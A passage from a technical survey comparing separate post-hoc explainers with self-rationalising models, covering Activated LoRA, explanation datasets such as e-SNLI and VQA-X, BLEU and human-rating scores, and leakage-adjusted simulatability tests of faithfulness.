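Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, solved this by applying the correction only after a short sequence of tokens that switches the adapter on. If *X* holds the internal vectors for a stretch of text, the keys are

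- before the switch: K = XW
- after the switch: K = X(W + Δ)

The same rule applies to the values. Everything before the switch matches what the frozen model computed, so the adapter can start from the stored vectors. In the running example, this reduces the total from 17.8 trillion operations to about 9.7 trillion, the same as for the joint model.

Greenewald and colleagues tested the method on adapters that evaluate a model's answer, a task with the same structure as explaining it. The evaluations ran up to 35 times faster than with ordinary LoRA, depending on the model and the length of the prompt. Li and colleagues built the method into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and measured speed-ups of up to 58 times when generating 16 tokens. The speed-up would be smaller for a 100-token explanation, because both kinds of adapter generate text at about the same speed.

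The method may reduce quality. Activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank than ordinary ones because they can't change how the model represents the earlier text. Li and colleagues report that accuracy is competitive overall but slightly lower on more complex tasks, including those that, like generating explanations, require outputs of several tokens. *LiveLoRA* (2026) lists other methods, including ICaRus and PrefillShare, which constrain training so that stored vectors stay reusable, and techniques for transferring those vectors between models.

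An explainer built this way receives the internal states behind the answer, and training it can't change the answer, because the frozen model answers with the adapter switched off. None of the earlier systems had both properties.

### How many human explanations does each approach need?

Labels are much cheaper to collect than explanations, so a developer may have many labelled examples but explanations for only a few. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, by Myeongjun Jang and Thomas Lukasiewicz, argues that this favours a separate explainer, because the task model can then train on every labelled example. They argue that a joint model or an explain-then-predict pipeline can train only on the examples with explanations.

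They tested this in all three designs with T5-base, a model with about 220 million parameters. The table gives answer accuracy, averaged over three training runs, on the e-SNLI test set and the validation set of the newer CoS-E release. The percentages are the share of human explanations available for training.

| System | e-SNLI, 10% | e-SNLI, 30% | e-SNLI, 100% | CoS-E, 30% | CoS-E, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
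| Task model with separate explainer | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Joint model | 87.7 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| Explain-then-predict pipeline | 83.9 | 87.1 | 89.2 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Pipeline with generated explanations added | 90.2 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

The first row is constant within each dataset because the task model never trains on explanations. The joint model loses about three points on e-SNLI when 90% of the explanations are missing, but Jang and Lukasiewicz also removed those examples' labels from its training data. It trained on roughly 55,000 sentence pairs, while the separate task model trained on all 549,000. The three-point drop therefore reflects the loss of labels as well as explanations.

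WT5's mixed training can use examples that have labels but no explanations. When Narang and colleagues removed most of the explanations from e-SNLI but kept every label, the accuracy of their 11-billion-parameter model stayed roughly constant. Accuracy on CoS-E also held steady as the number of explanations fell towards 100.

WT5 was about fifty times larger, so its result is not a clean test of a small joint model. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, point out that the standard T5 models had already been trained on the full SNLI training set. If that applies to the T5-base model that Jang and Lukasiewicz used, their joint model had already been trained on the labels they meant to withhold, and the three-point gap on e-SNLI may understate how much accuracy is lost without those labels.

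The pipeline can also recover its missing examples. In the last row of the table, an explainer learns from the human explanations and then writes explanations for the whole training set, which the answering model trains on. With 10% of the human explanations, this raised accuracy on e-SNLI from 83.9 to 90.2. As in CAGE, the answering model then trains on explanations similar to those it receives in use, but this takes extra computing time.

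A model may need few human examples to learn to write explanations. After the large WT5 model trained on 100 explanations from e-SNLI, its explanations matched human wording better than those of the best earlier system. Narang and colleagues also trained it on e-SNLI together with MNLI, a more varied inference dataset that had labels but no explanations. Human raters accepted 82% of its explanations for MNLI. A separate explainer of similar size might transfer just as well, so this result mostly reflects what a large pretrained model can do. Developers who prompt a current language model often need no human explanations.

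### What learning to explain does to the answers

A fully separate explainer doesn't change the answers, so a hospital that has already tested a diagnostic model could add one without retesting the diagnoses. Joint training can change the answers and make them less accurate. On CoS-E, the joint model scored 53.4 even with all the explanations available, compared with 57.7 for the separate task model. Both trained on the same labelled questions, so the gap can't be due to missing data. On e-SNLI, which has far more data, the two designs performed almost equally.

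Larger models seem to lose less accuracy when they also produce explanations. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 87.6 without explanations, and WT5, built from the same model, scored 86.6 with them. The explanations in MultiRC are passages copied from the text rather than new sentences.

Comparisons between finished systems are less informative. On VQA-X, a dataset of questions about images with explanations for the answers, NLX-GPT answered 83.1% of questions correctly and e-UG 80.5%. Sammani and colleagues took this as a sign that learning to explain can help a model answer. But e-UG scored higher on e-SNLI-VE, which replaces the premise of an inference problem with an image, with 79.5% against 73.9% for NLX-GPT. The systems differ in their encoders, language models and earlier training, and e-UG also trains its two parts together, so neither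 result isolates the effect of joint generation.

Sammani and colleagues also found cases in which NLX-GPT's answer was right and its explanation wrong, or the reverse. They suspected this was partly because the loss weights all words equally. They tried several remedies, including giving the answer more weight, but none helped.

Ross and colleagues ran a much better controlled experiment. They trained six pretrained models from the T5, GPT-2 and BART families, with 140 to 774 million parameters, each with and without explanations. The explaining models gave the answer before the explanation. Their training data contained every example twice, once with only the label and once with the explanation added, because this had worked better in early trials. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples for natural-language inference and from 1,000 to 7,598 for commonsense questions. In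 total, they trained more than 700 models.

They also measured robustness, meaning how well a model performs when shortcuts in its training data stop working, to see whether training on human explanations makes a model rely on better reasons. One test used a "hard" subset of the original inference questions, which includes, for example, entailment pairs that contain *sleeping*, a word that usually signals a contradiction.

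Explanations helped most when data were scarce. The larger BART model, trained on 1,000 inference examples without explanations, scored 84.6% on the ordinary test and 73.8% on the hard subset. Training with explanations raised these scores by about 1.1 and 2.0 points, although the second gain is only about twice its standard error. When Ross and colleagues paired each example with another example's explanation, the scores fell 0.6 and 2.5 points below those of the model trained without explanations. The benefit therefore came from the content of the explanations, not just from training the model to write more text.

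With more data, the effect often reversed. With the larger inference training sets, explanations reduced robustness on at least some measures for every model except the larger BART. Both T5 models did worse with explanations on HANS, a dataset that tests reliance on superficial sentence patterns, at every data size. Within each family, the larger model generally gained more robustness or lost less. The results for everyday questions were more mixed, and many of the improvements on hard questions were no larger than the standard error.

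The type of explanation also affected accuracy. For everyday questions, Ross and colleagues used ECQA, a dataset with separate explanations of why the right answer is right and why the others are wrong. With 1,000 examples, explanations of the right answer raised the larger BART model's accuracy by 2.2 points from a baseline of 48.3%, while explanations of the wrong answers lowered it by 4.1 points. Cutting the longer explanations to the same maximum length did not remove the loss.

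The models in these experiments were fairly small and learned to explain through training. Prompted models carry a similar risk, because asking for an explanation can change the answer even though the weights stay the same. In either case, a developer has to compare the model's answers with and without explanations. Ordinary accuracy is not enough, because a joint model can keep its score on the usual test while relying more on words like *sleeping*. Ross and colleagues found that changes in ordinary test accuracy only partly predicted changes in robustness, with correlations as low as about 0.5.

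## What do the benchmarks measure, and which approach scores higher?

Most comparisons of explanation quality use datasets in which people have written an explanation for each correct answer. These benchmarks usually report how often a system answers correctly and score its explanations, either by human ratings or by similarity to the human-written ones. Neither measure requires knowing how a system reached its answers, so post-hoc and self-rationalising systems can be compared on the same questions.

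### The datasets

The main text datasets are e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA. ECQA's explanations are more detailed than CoS-E's, but their quality is uneven. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) judged that 49% of a sample of ECQA's human-written explanations gave a valid reason for the label, compared with 77% for e-SNLI. They noticed that the "wrong" choices in ECQA are often just less likely than the right one, so it is hard to explain why they are wrong.

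For images, the main datasets are VQA-X, VCR and e-SNLI-VE. VQA-X has about 33,000 questions on 28,000 photographs. For example, the answer to "What is the woman in the image doing?" is "surfing", and the human explanation is "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard". Anyone could guess that explanation from the answer without seeing the photograph, and Kayser and colleagues consider many VQA-X explanations trivial for this reason. VCR uses images from films, and its questions, such as what would happen if one character gave another a bottle of wine, require more knowledge of people and situations.

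The premises in e-SNLI were originally captions, so Kayser and colleagues built e-SNLI-VE by replacing each caption with the photograph it described. This introduced labelling errors, because a photograph shows more than its caption mentions. For example, the caption "A man and woman getting married" leaves open whether the couple is inside a church, so the original label was neutral. The photograph shows an outdoor wedding, so that label is wrong. In a sample of 535 pairs, about 39% of the neutral labels were wrong. Crowd workers relabelled the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, and automatic filters removed many bad examples from the training set. Even so, about 13% of the remaining training labels in the sample were wrong and about 25% of the explanations were bad. The task is also ambiguous. When three of the researchers labelled 100 pairs independently, they all agreed on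 only 54.

The e-ViL benchmark combines these three image datasets with fixed scoring rules. All four systems in its first comparison had a task model and a separate explainer, so it did not include self-rationalising models. That comparison came later, when other researchers tested their own systems under similar rules.

### Scores for similarity to human explanations

The easiest way to score an explanation is to measure its overlap with a human-written one. BLEU, first developed for machine translation, measures the share of words in the generated text that also appear in the human text, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. BLEU-4 multiplies these four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the generated text is shorter than the human text.

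Suppose the human explanation is "A land rover is a vehicle" and a system writes "A land rover is not a vehicle". The two texts share six of the seven generated words, four of the six pairs, two of the five triples and one of the four sequences of four words:

BLEU-4 = (6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.49

Researchers usually multiply this by 100, which gives 49. A true explanation from another system, "Land rovers are vehicles", shares only the word "land" with the human text and no word pairs, so it scores 0, far below the false explanation.

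Other scores are more flexible. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and BERTScore compares vectors that a language model computes for the words. Both would treat "rovers" as close to "rover", but they still penalise a system for giving a different good reason. For example, Kayser and colleagues point out that a girl's big smile and a goal her team has just scored can both explain the answer that she is happy.

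e-ViL compares ten automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. A correlation of 1 means that a score ranks the explanations exactly as the human ratings do, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. BERTScore had the highest overall correlation, at 0.29, and BLEU-4 reached 0.22. The correlations were higher on VQA-X, where METEOR reached 0.44, but none exceeded 0.21 on e-SNLI-VE or 0.14 on VCR.

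Automatic metrics that correlate this weakly with human ratings can rank systems in the wrong order. When Plüster and colleagues asked people to rate explanations from two sizes of their joint model, OFA-X, on VCR, the larger version scored 77.8 and the smaller 68.9, although the smaller had a slightly higher BERTScore.

### Human ratings

In e-ViL, raters first answer the question themselves, and their ratings count only if they get it right. They then see a human-written explanation and a generated one, without knowing which is which, and decide whether each justifies the answer, given the image and the question. A "yes" counts as 1, a "weak yes" as 2/3, a "weak no" as 1/3 and a "no" as 0. If three raters choose "yes", "weak yes" and "no", the explanation scores (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.56. The system's score is the average over about 300 explanations, multiplied by 100. Human-written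 explanations scored 84.5 on VQA-X, 76.2 on e-SNLI-VE and 77.3 on VCR, so 100 is not a realistic target.

These ratings measure only plausibility. Raters judge whether the sentence fits the image and the answer, without knowing how the system chose that answer. For example, a task model might answer "surfing" whenever a photograph shows the sea. If the photograph shows a woman surfing, an explainer that writes "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" can get full marks, even though the surfboard played no part in the answer.

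Overlap scores have the same limitation, because the people who wrote the reference explanations knew nothing about the model either. Kayser and colleagues left faithfulness to future work. Plüster and colleagues warn that the more persuasive explanations become, the riskier it is to use them without knowing whether they are faithful.

### What happens to explanations of wrong answers

e-ViL scores explanations only when the system's answer is correct, on the simplifying assumption that any explanation of a wrong answer is itself wrong. This is *filtered* scoring. *Unfiltered* scoring includes every explanation. On the 14,740 test pairs of e-SNLI-VE, filtering removes about 3,000 of e-UG's explanations and about 3,800 of NLX-GPT's.

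Filtered scoring ignores explanations of wrong answers, which are the ones users most need because they could reveal the mistake. In one failure that Sammani and colleagues published, NLX-GPT answered "no" to the question "Is it raining?" and gave the explanation "because the ground is wet and the sky is grey". If it was raining, that explanation gives the user a good reason to doubt the answer. An explanation such as "because the sky is clear" would make the same mistake harder to notice.

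Filtering also means each system is rated on a different set of questions. The questions left for a less accurate system are probably easier, and may also be easier to explain. Kayser and colleagues considered using only questions that every system answered correctly, but that set would have been skewed towards questions the weakest system could answer, and later systems might not have answered them all correctly.

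They added an overall score instead:

overall score = task accuracy × explanation score

This is equivalent to scoring every explanation of a wrong answer as zero. A system can no longer score highly by answering only a few questions correctly and explaining those well. But an explanation that makes a mistake visible scores zero, just like one that hides it.

Including explanations of wrong answers barely changes an overlap score. On e-SNLI-VE, OFA-X's explanations had an average BERTScore of 80.9 for correctly answered questions and 80.6 for all questions. OFA-X answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so its explanations of wrong answers must have averaged about 79, almost as high as its explanations of right answers.

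Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, studied how people respond to the explanations that filtering removes. They gave the systems greyscale images and showed 160 participants the colour originals, without telling them about the change. They chose questions that a system answered correctly with the colour image and wrongly with the greyscale one. Half the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. On VQA-X, they tested NLX-GPT and PJ-X, an older system that answers first and then explains with a separate component. The table gives average ratings for wrong answers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

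| System | Competence, answer only | Competence, with explanation | Colour recognition, answer only | Colour recognition, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT (joint) | 1.64 | 1.96 | 1.73 | 2.36 |
| PJ-X (two steps) | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 2.25 |

The explanations made both systems seem better at recognising colours, although neither had access to colour. In one case, NLX-GPT wrongly answered that the season was fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It probably inferred the colour from how trees usually look. BERTScore barely reflected the problem, since NLX-GPT's explanations scored 0.72 both with and without colour. Each system contributed only 16 wrong answers on VQA-X, so the small differences between the two rows mean little. Still, there is no sign that the joint design protected users from being misled.

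### e-UG against NLX-GPT

The most direct published comparison on images is between e-UG, which has a separate explainer, and NLX-GPT, a joint model. The overlap scores and human ratings below are filtered. Sammani and colleagues did not report overall scores for NLX-GPT, so the ones given here are its accuracy multiplied by its human rating.

| Measure | e-UG, VQA-X | NLX-GPT, VQA-X | e-UG, e-SNLI-VE | NLX-GPT, e-SNLI-VE |
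|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 23.2 | 28.5 | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| METEOR | 22.1 | 23.1 | 19.6 | 18.8 |
| BERTScore | 87.0 | 86.9 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| Human rating | 71.5 | 83.2 | 68.9 | 67.4 |
| Task accuracy | 80.5 | 83.1 | 79.5 | 73.9 |
| Overall score | 57.6 | 69.1 | 54.8 | 49.8 |

The ranking depends on the dataset. NLX-GPT leads by 11.5 points overall on VQA-X, and e-UG leads by 5.0 on e-SNLI-VE. The overlap scores don't consistently match human ratings. On VQA-X, the two systems have almost the same BERTScore even though their human ratings differ by nearly 12 points. On e-SNLI-VE, NLX-GPT has the higher BLEU-4 score, but raters slightly preferred e-UG.

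Whether one model or two wrote the output is only one of several differences between these systems.

| | e-UG | NLX-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | Regions from an object detector | Patches of the whole image, from CLIP |
| Language model | GPT-2 | A smaller, distilled GPT-2 |
| Extra preparation for VQA-X | Training on VQA v2, the larger set that VQA-X comes from | Training on image captions |
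| Extra preparation for e-SNLI-VE | None | A detector that adds up to 15 words for things in the image |
| Credit for VQA-X answers | Partial credit for less common answers | Full credit for any accepted answer |
| Raters | Recruited for e-ViL | Recruited separately |

The image encoder alone could account for much of the gap in overlap scores. Sammani and colleagues trained versions of NLX-GPT with different encoders, without the caption training. METEOR on VQA-X was 22.6 with CLIP's vision transformer and 19.5 with a ResNet-101, an older encoder trained only to classify images. The lower score is well below e-UG's 22.1, and the 3.1-point difference between encoders is about three times the one-point gap between NLX-GPT and e-UG.

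The VQA-X accuracy figures are not quite comparable either. In e-ViL, an answer that few annotators gave may earn only a third of a point, while Sammani and colleagues counted any answer on the accepted list as fully correct. This more lenient rule could account for some or all of NLX-GPT's 2.6-point lead.

Different raters can also shift the scores by several points. When Plüster and colleagues repeated the e-ViL procedure with their own raters, human-written explanations scored 89.9 on VQA-X and 85.0 on e-SNLI-VE, which is 5.4 and 8.8 points higher than in the original study. Sammani and colleagues gave no such reference score for these datasets, so it's impossible to correct for how strict their raters were. e-UG's lead of 1.5 points in human ratings on e-SNLI-VE is too small to show a real difference. NLX-GPT's lead on VQA-X is larger than the 5.4- and 8.8-point shifts between raters,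 so it probably reflects a real difference in plausibility, though using a single model may not be the cause.

OFA-X later outscored both systems on both datasets. Its human ratings were 89.5 on VQA-X and 85.7 on e-SNLI-VE, about the same as its raters gave human-written explanations. In e-UG's own study, e-UG reached only 85% and 90% of the human-written score. Plüster and colleagues conclude that OFA-X's much broader earlier training mattered more than its joint architecture. They did not build a version with a separate explainer, so they did not test the effect of the design directly.

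### Two versions of GPT-2

Kunz and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on text. They trained one GPT-2 model only to write explanations and another to predict the label as well, using a weighted sum of the two losses. For ECQA, each model received a question and one of its five answer choices. The label was "justify" if the choice was right and "refute" if it was wrong.

Neither model received the label as input, so the generation-only model had to write an explanation without being told whether to argue for or against the choice. It is therefore not a post-hoc explainer, which would be given the label. The comparison isolates the effect of learning to predict labels alongside explanations, but it doesn't show how a separate explainer with access to the label would have scored.

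Three of the researchers rated 200 examples from each dataset. They also trained BERT to choose the correct answer given the question and the generated explanations, to test whether the explanations were useful to another model. In the table, "valid" means the explanation gives a valid line of reasoning for the correct label.

| Source of explanations | ECQA, valid | ECQA, BERT accuracy | e-SNLI, valid | e-SNLI, BERT accuracy |
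|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8% | – | 89.8% |
| Generation-only GPT-2 | 28.5% | 46.0% | 67.0% | 86.6% |
| Jointly trained GPT-2 | 10.7% | 46.8% | 68.8% | 86.3% |
| Human | 49.0% | 94.5% | 77.2% | 99.3% |

On ECQA, the raters found the generation-only model's explanations valid almost three times as often as the other model's, but BERT did equally well with either set. On e-SNLI, both models received similar ratings, and BERT was slightly less accurate with their explanations than without any.

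Kunz and colleagues suggest that the jointly trained model's mistakes may have contained useful hints. One question is about how an archaeologist felt on seeing artefacts that he knew were fake, and the proposed answer is "painful memories". The generation-only model generated "Painful memories is not a feeling", which is sensible but adds little. The jointly trained model generated an irrelevant sentence about someone who fears being embarrassed. A rater would reject it, but the words "fear" and "embarrassed" might point BERT towards a better choice. Kunz and colleagues did not test this. It's also possible that BERT used wording that tends to accompany one label, as the second model in an explain-then-predict pipeline can.

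The gain on ECQA also depended on how BERT was trained. The figures above are for versions trained on generated explanations. When BERT was trained on human explanations and then tested on generated ones, its accuracy fell to 25.3% with explanations from the generation-only model and 23.1% with those from the jointly trained model, not far above the 20% expected by chance. Accuracy fell because BERT had learned to rely on explanations that were usually right, and the generated ones were often wrong.

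Neither the ratings nor BERT's accuracy measures faithfulness, because both use the correct label as the standard, whatever the jointly trained model predicted. Suppose that model wrongly predicted "justify" for "painful memories" and accurately explained why it chose that answer. Raters would mark the explanation as invalid, and it might mislead BERT. Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that wrong predictions may have lowered the joint model's ratings. Measures such as leakage-adjusted simulatability instead test how well a simulator predicts the task model's own output.

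Sammani and colleagues proposed a similar usefulness test for images. They trained a small language model to recover the answer from the question and a human-written explanation, then tested it on NLX-GPT's explanations. Its accuracy was 77.8% on VQA-X and 73.4% on e-SNLI-VE, compared with 86.4% and 93.1% for human explanations. Label leakage can raise this score whether or not the explanations are faithful. They published these results only for their own system, NLX-GPT, so it can't be compared with e-UG on this test.

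### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a self-rationalising model with an otherwise identical task model that has a separate explainer. Newer work on images and text mostly varies other factors.

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing the two approaches on the older image datasets. It tests a separate explainer for a frozen classifier on VQA-X, e-SNLI-VE and a set of hateful memes. GPT-2 writes the explanation from the classifier's internal vector, and additional losses train the explainer to reproduce the classifier's predictions, even after the researchers swap some internal values between two inputs. The explainer scored higher than the other methods on the paper's own measure of faithfulness. However, the classifiers can't write text, so there is no self-rationalising version of the same task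 model to compare it with.

Several newer evaluations test only explanations that a model gives of its own answers. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a vision-language model usually answers first and then explains its answer. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar edit the image to remove things that the explanation mentions, then check whether the answer changes accordingly. On 120 questions, they found substantial gaps in faithfulness across several models. The test could also be applied to a separate explainer, but they did not include one.

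In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) use e-SNLI-VE to compare answer-first and explanation-first output from the same model. They considered the dataset's human explanations too loosely tied to the decision, so they had a vision-language model write new ones for 100,000 training examples. Similarity to the original human explanations is therefore an even weaker measure of systems trained this way.

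For text, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares a model's own explanations with sentences based on feature attributions, which estimate how much each part of the input affected the answer. The explainer that writes these sentences is instructed to produce one fluent explanation that draws on the most important words and passages. It has evidence about what influenced the task model, whereas the separate explainers trained on e-SNLI had only the input and the answer. Other recent work on language models uses simulatability to compare explainers directly. For example, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses normalised simulatability gain, which measures how much an explanation improves a simulator's predictions.

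## Which approach was more faithful in models trained on human explanations?

No experiment on these models established that either approach was more faithful. From 2020 onwards, several groups tested models, mostly T5-base, trained on e-SNLI, CoS-E and similar datasets. They found that explainers usually do better when they receive the answer, and that joint models pass some basic checks. Only one group directly compared a separate explainer with a joint model, and its measure mostly reflects which system answered more questions correctly. The models were small even for their time, so the results may not hold for current language models.

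### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to correct for label leakage and for guesses that need only the input. Their simulator is another T5-base model, trained to predict the task model's answers. They randomly hid the input or the explanation during training so that the simulator could later predict each answer from both, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone.

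An explanation counts as leaking if the guess from the explanation alone is right. The other two guesses determine its effect, which is 1 if adding the explanation turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it turns a right guess into a wrong one, and 0 if it makes no difference. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the choices are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The explanation, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", leaks the answer. It also corrects the simulator's guess, so its effect is 1.

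LAS averages the effects separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the midpoint. Write 1[ŷ | x, e] for a value that is 1 when the simulator guesses the task model's answer ŷ correctly from *x* and *e*, and 0 otherwise. With *k* = 1 for the leaking group, *k* = 0 for the other, and *n*ₖ for the number of answers in each group:

LASₖ = (1 / nₖ) × Σ (1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x])

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

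Suppose a task model gives 100 answers, 80 of them with leaking explanations.

| Explanations | Answers | Right guesses from the input | Right guesses with the explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 | 76 | +25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 6 | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 66 | 82 | +16 points |

The explanations raise the simulator's accuracy by 25 points when they give the answer away and lower it by 20 points when they don't. The raw gain is 16 points, but LAS, which weights the two cases equally, is only (25 − 20) / 2 = 2.5.

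Equal weighting makes the score sensitive to the smaller group. One more right guess among the 20 non-leaking explanations would double LAS to 5, while one more among the 80 leaking ones would add only 0.6. This matters because trained explainers leak often. For one of the T5 designs, the simulator predicted 99.97% of the answers on SNLI, and the LAS estimate was very uncertain.

Three of the researchers also acted as simulators for 600 answers. They agreed fairly well with T5 on whether an explanation leaked the answer (a correlation of 0.53), but only weakly on whether it helped (0.29). When T5 needed the explanation to guess correctly, the human simulators also needed it in only about 31% of cases. Often they could already guess the answer from the input. LAS therefore measures how useful an explanation is to one particular simulator. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa,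 the human explanations' score on SNLI fell from 4.3 to −1.1.

### Four T5 designs

Hase and colleagues compared two serial designs, in which a second model reads the explanations before it answers, with two multi-task designs, in which one model answers and explains in separate runs. Only one explainer in each pair was given an answer to justify. The table gives LAS with 95% confidence intervals. CoS-E's questions come from CommonsenseQA.

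| Source of explanations | Explainer receives an answer | SNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | Yes | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 |
| Serial | No | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Multi-task | Yes | 4.3 ± 4.1 | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| Multi-task | No | −15.8 ± 1.8 | −7.1 ± 3.6 |
| Human | Yes | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 14.7 ± 3.8 |

For the human explanations, the simulator predicts the correct label that the person was justifying. That row is therefore a useful reference point, but it doesn't measure how well people explain a model.

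Receiving an answer helped in both designs and on both datasets. Some of the intervals overlap, but Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more random training seeds, and the explainer that received an answer scored higher in all twelve comparisons. Without the answer, the multi-task explainer's explanations often supported a different answer from the model's, and the non-leaking ones misled the simulator. The serial explainer's explanations, when it had no answer, tended to leak when the simulator could already guess the answer from the input.

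The serial design also scored higher than the multi-task design when both received an answer. This held for all three seeds on both datasets, although the size of the gap varied a lot. On CommonsenseQA, the multi-task score ranged from −1.3 to 6.3. The serial design uses two models and the multi-task design uses one, but this result does not necessarily mean that separate models are better than joint ones.

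But the gap could have another cause. The serial task model reads an explanation for every possible answer before it chooses, so the explanation shown to the simulator helped determine the answer. The simulator is also a T5-base model, and it guesses from much of the same text the task model used. In the multi-task design, the answer depends on the input alone, so the explanation does not influence it.

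The experiment by Hase and colleagues is good evidence that an explainer should be given the answer it has to explain. It can't show whether the explainer should be the task model, because it tested neither an ordinary post-hoc system nor a joint model like WT5.

### Training explanations to help a simulator

If simulatability is the goal, a model could train for it directly instead of only imitating human sentences. Hase and colleagues tried this with the multi-task designs by training the task model and the simulator together. Writing *s* for the simulator's probabilities, they added this term to the task model's loss:

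L = −[α · log s(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) · log s(ŷ | e)]

The first part rewards an explanation that helps the simulator when it also has the input. The second penalises an explanation that gives the answer away by itself. The weight α was 0.8 for CommonsenseQA and 0.9 for SNLI, so helping the simulator counted for much more than avoiding leakage. Only the explanations were optimised this way, because the goal was to improve them without changing the answers to suit the simulator.

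Gradient training needs continuous changes, but choosing a word is a discrete step, so Hase and colleagues tried two workarounds. The first treated each word choice as a smooth mixture when computing the gradients. It reduced leakage in one case from 86% to 75%, but only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant, an improvement from −15.8 to −10.1 on SNLI for the multi-task explainer without the answer. Even that result is doubtful, because the same design had scored −5.6 and −4.7 with the two other random seeds without any simulatability training. The second method, reinforcement learning, was unstable in training and reduced the score in some cases.

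Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, returned to the idea with models of up to 235 billion parameters. They trained chain-of-thought reasoning rather than explanations modelled on human ones, and their simulator had to predict the model's answer to a different input. For example, the model might receive a question with the added claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The simulator reads the model's reasoning and answer, then predicts what the model would answer without that claim. It can't just repeat the current answer, because the claim may have changed it.

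The training rewarded reasoning that led the simulator to correct predictions, and the model rewrote much of its own misleading reasoning to provide better examples. The simulator's score for detecting the influence of such cues, which also penalises false alarms, rose by about 35 points, but its accuracy on more general related questions rose by only about 2. The gains also did not carry over to cues against an answer instead of for one. So training for simulatability can work much better than it did in 2020, but the large gain was for a narrow kind of influence that the training targeted directly.

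### Recovering the label from the explanation

Another test of an explanation is whether a classifier can predict the label from it. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a T5 classifier on human explanations, then gave it explanations from a joint model and from an explain-then-predict pipeline. For CoS-E, the classifier also saw the answer choices but not the question. It predicted the correct label more often from the joint model's explanations than from the pipeline's: 90.5% against 89.1% on e-SNLI, 62.0% against 53.5% on the older release of CoS-E, and 53.2% against 45.5% on the newer one.

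*Are Training Resources Insufficient?* repeated the test and added a separate explainer, which makes it the most direct comparison of the two approaches in this group of studies. The separate explainer scored higher on the newer release of CoS-E, with 58.0% against 52.0% for the joint model. On the older release and on e-SNLI, the two differed by less than one point.

In both studies, however, the classifier had to recover the *correct* label, regardless of the system's answer, so the systems' own accuracy on the newer CoS-E questions matters a lot.

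| Study | System | Correct label recovered from explanations | System's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Explain-then-predict pipeline | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Joint model | 53.2% | 55.6% |
| *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* | Explain-then-predict pipeline | 36.2% | 46.9% |
| *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* | Joint model | 52.0% | 53.4% |
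| *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* | Task model with separate explainer | 58.0% | 57.7% |

The two figures in the first row are identical because the classifier is the second half of that pipeline. In the other study, the pipeline's second model also receives the question, which is why the pipeline does better than the classifier.

A useless separate explainer that only repeated the label it received would score almost the same as the real one. For the hamburger question, it would write "The answer is 'have fun'". A classifier could recover the task model's answer from such explanations every time, and that answer would be correct 57.7% of the time. The joint model's explanations scored lower largely because its answers were wrong more often. Its accuracy was 4.3 points lower, and its label recovery was 6.0 points lower.

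Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their second measure, which compares the accuracy of a model given the input and explanation with that of a model given only the input. An explanation that accurately supports a wrong answer would lower this score, just as a bad explanation would. On the newer CoS-E questions, human explanations raised accuracy by 19.1 points, while the joint model's explanations lowered it by 6.1 and the pipeline's by 12.8.

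Using the task model's own answers as the target would remove the effect of accuracy and test whether the explanation agrees with the answer, which a faithful explanation should normally do. But the explainer that repeats the label would get a perfect score.

Jang and Lukasiewicz give an example of how closely a separate explainer can follow the label it is given. The premise is that a bird is flapping its wings on the water, and the hypothesis is that a duck is swimming in the lake. The task model wrongly predicted a contradiction, and the explainer wrote "A bird is not a duck." Given the correct label, neutral, the same explainer began with "Not all birds are a duck." They see this flexibility as an advantage because a developer can compare the arguments for different labels. However, a convincing explanation may reflect the label supplied more than why the task model chose it.

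### Two necessary conditions for joint models

Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested whether a joint model's answers and explanations depend on the same things. They treated this shared dependence as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

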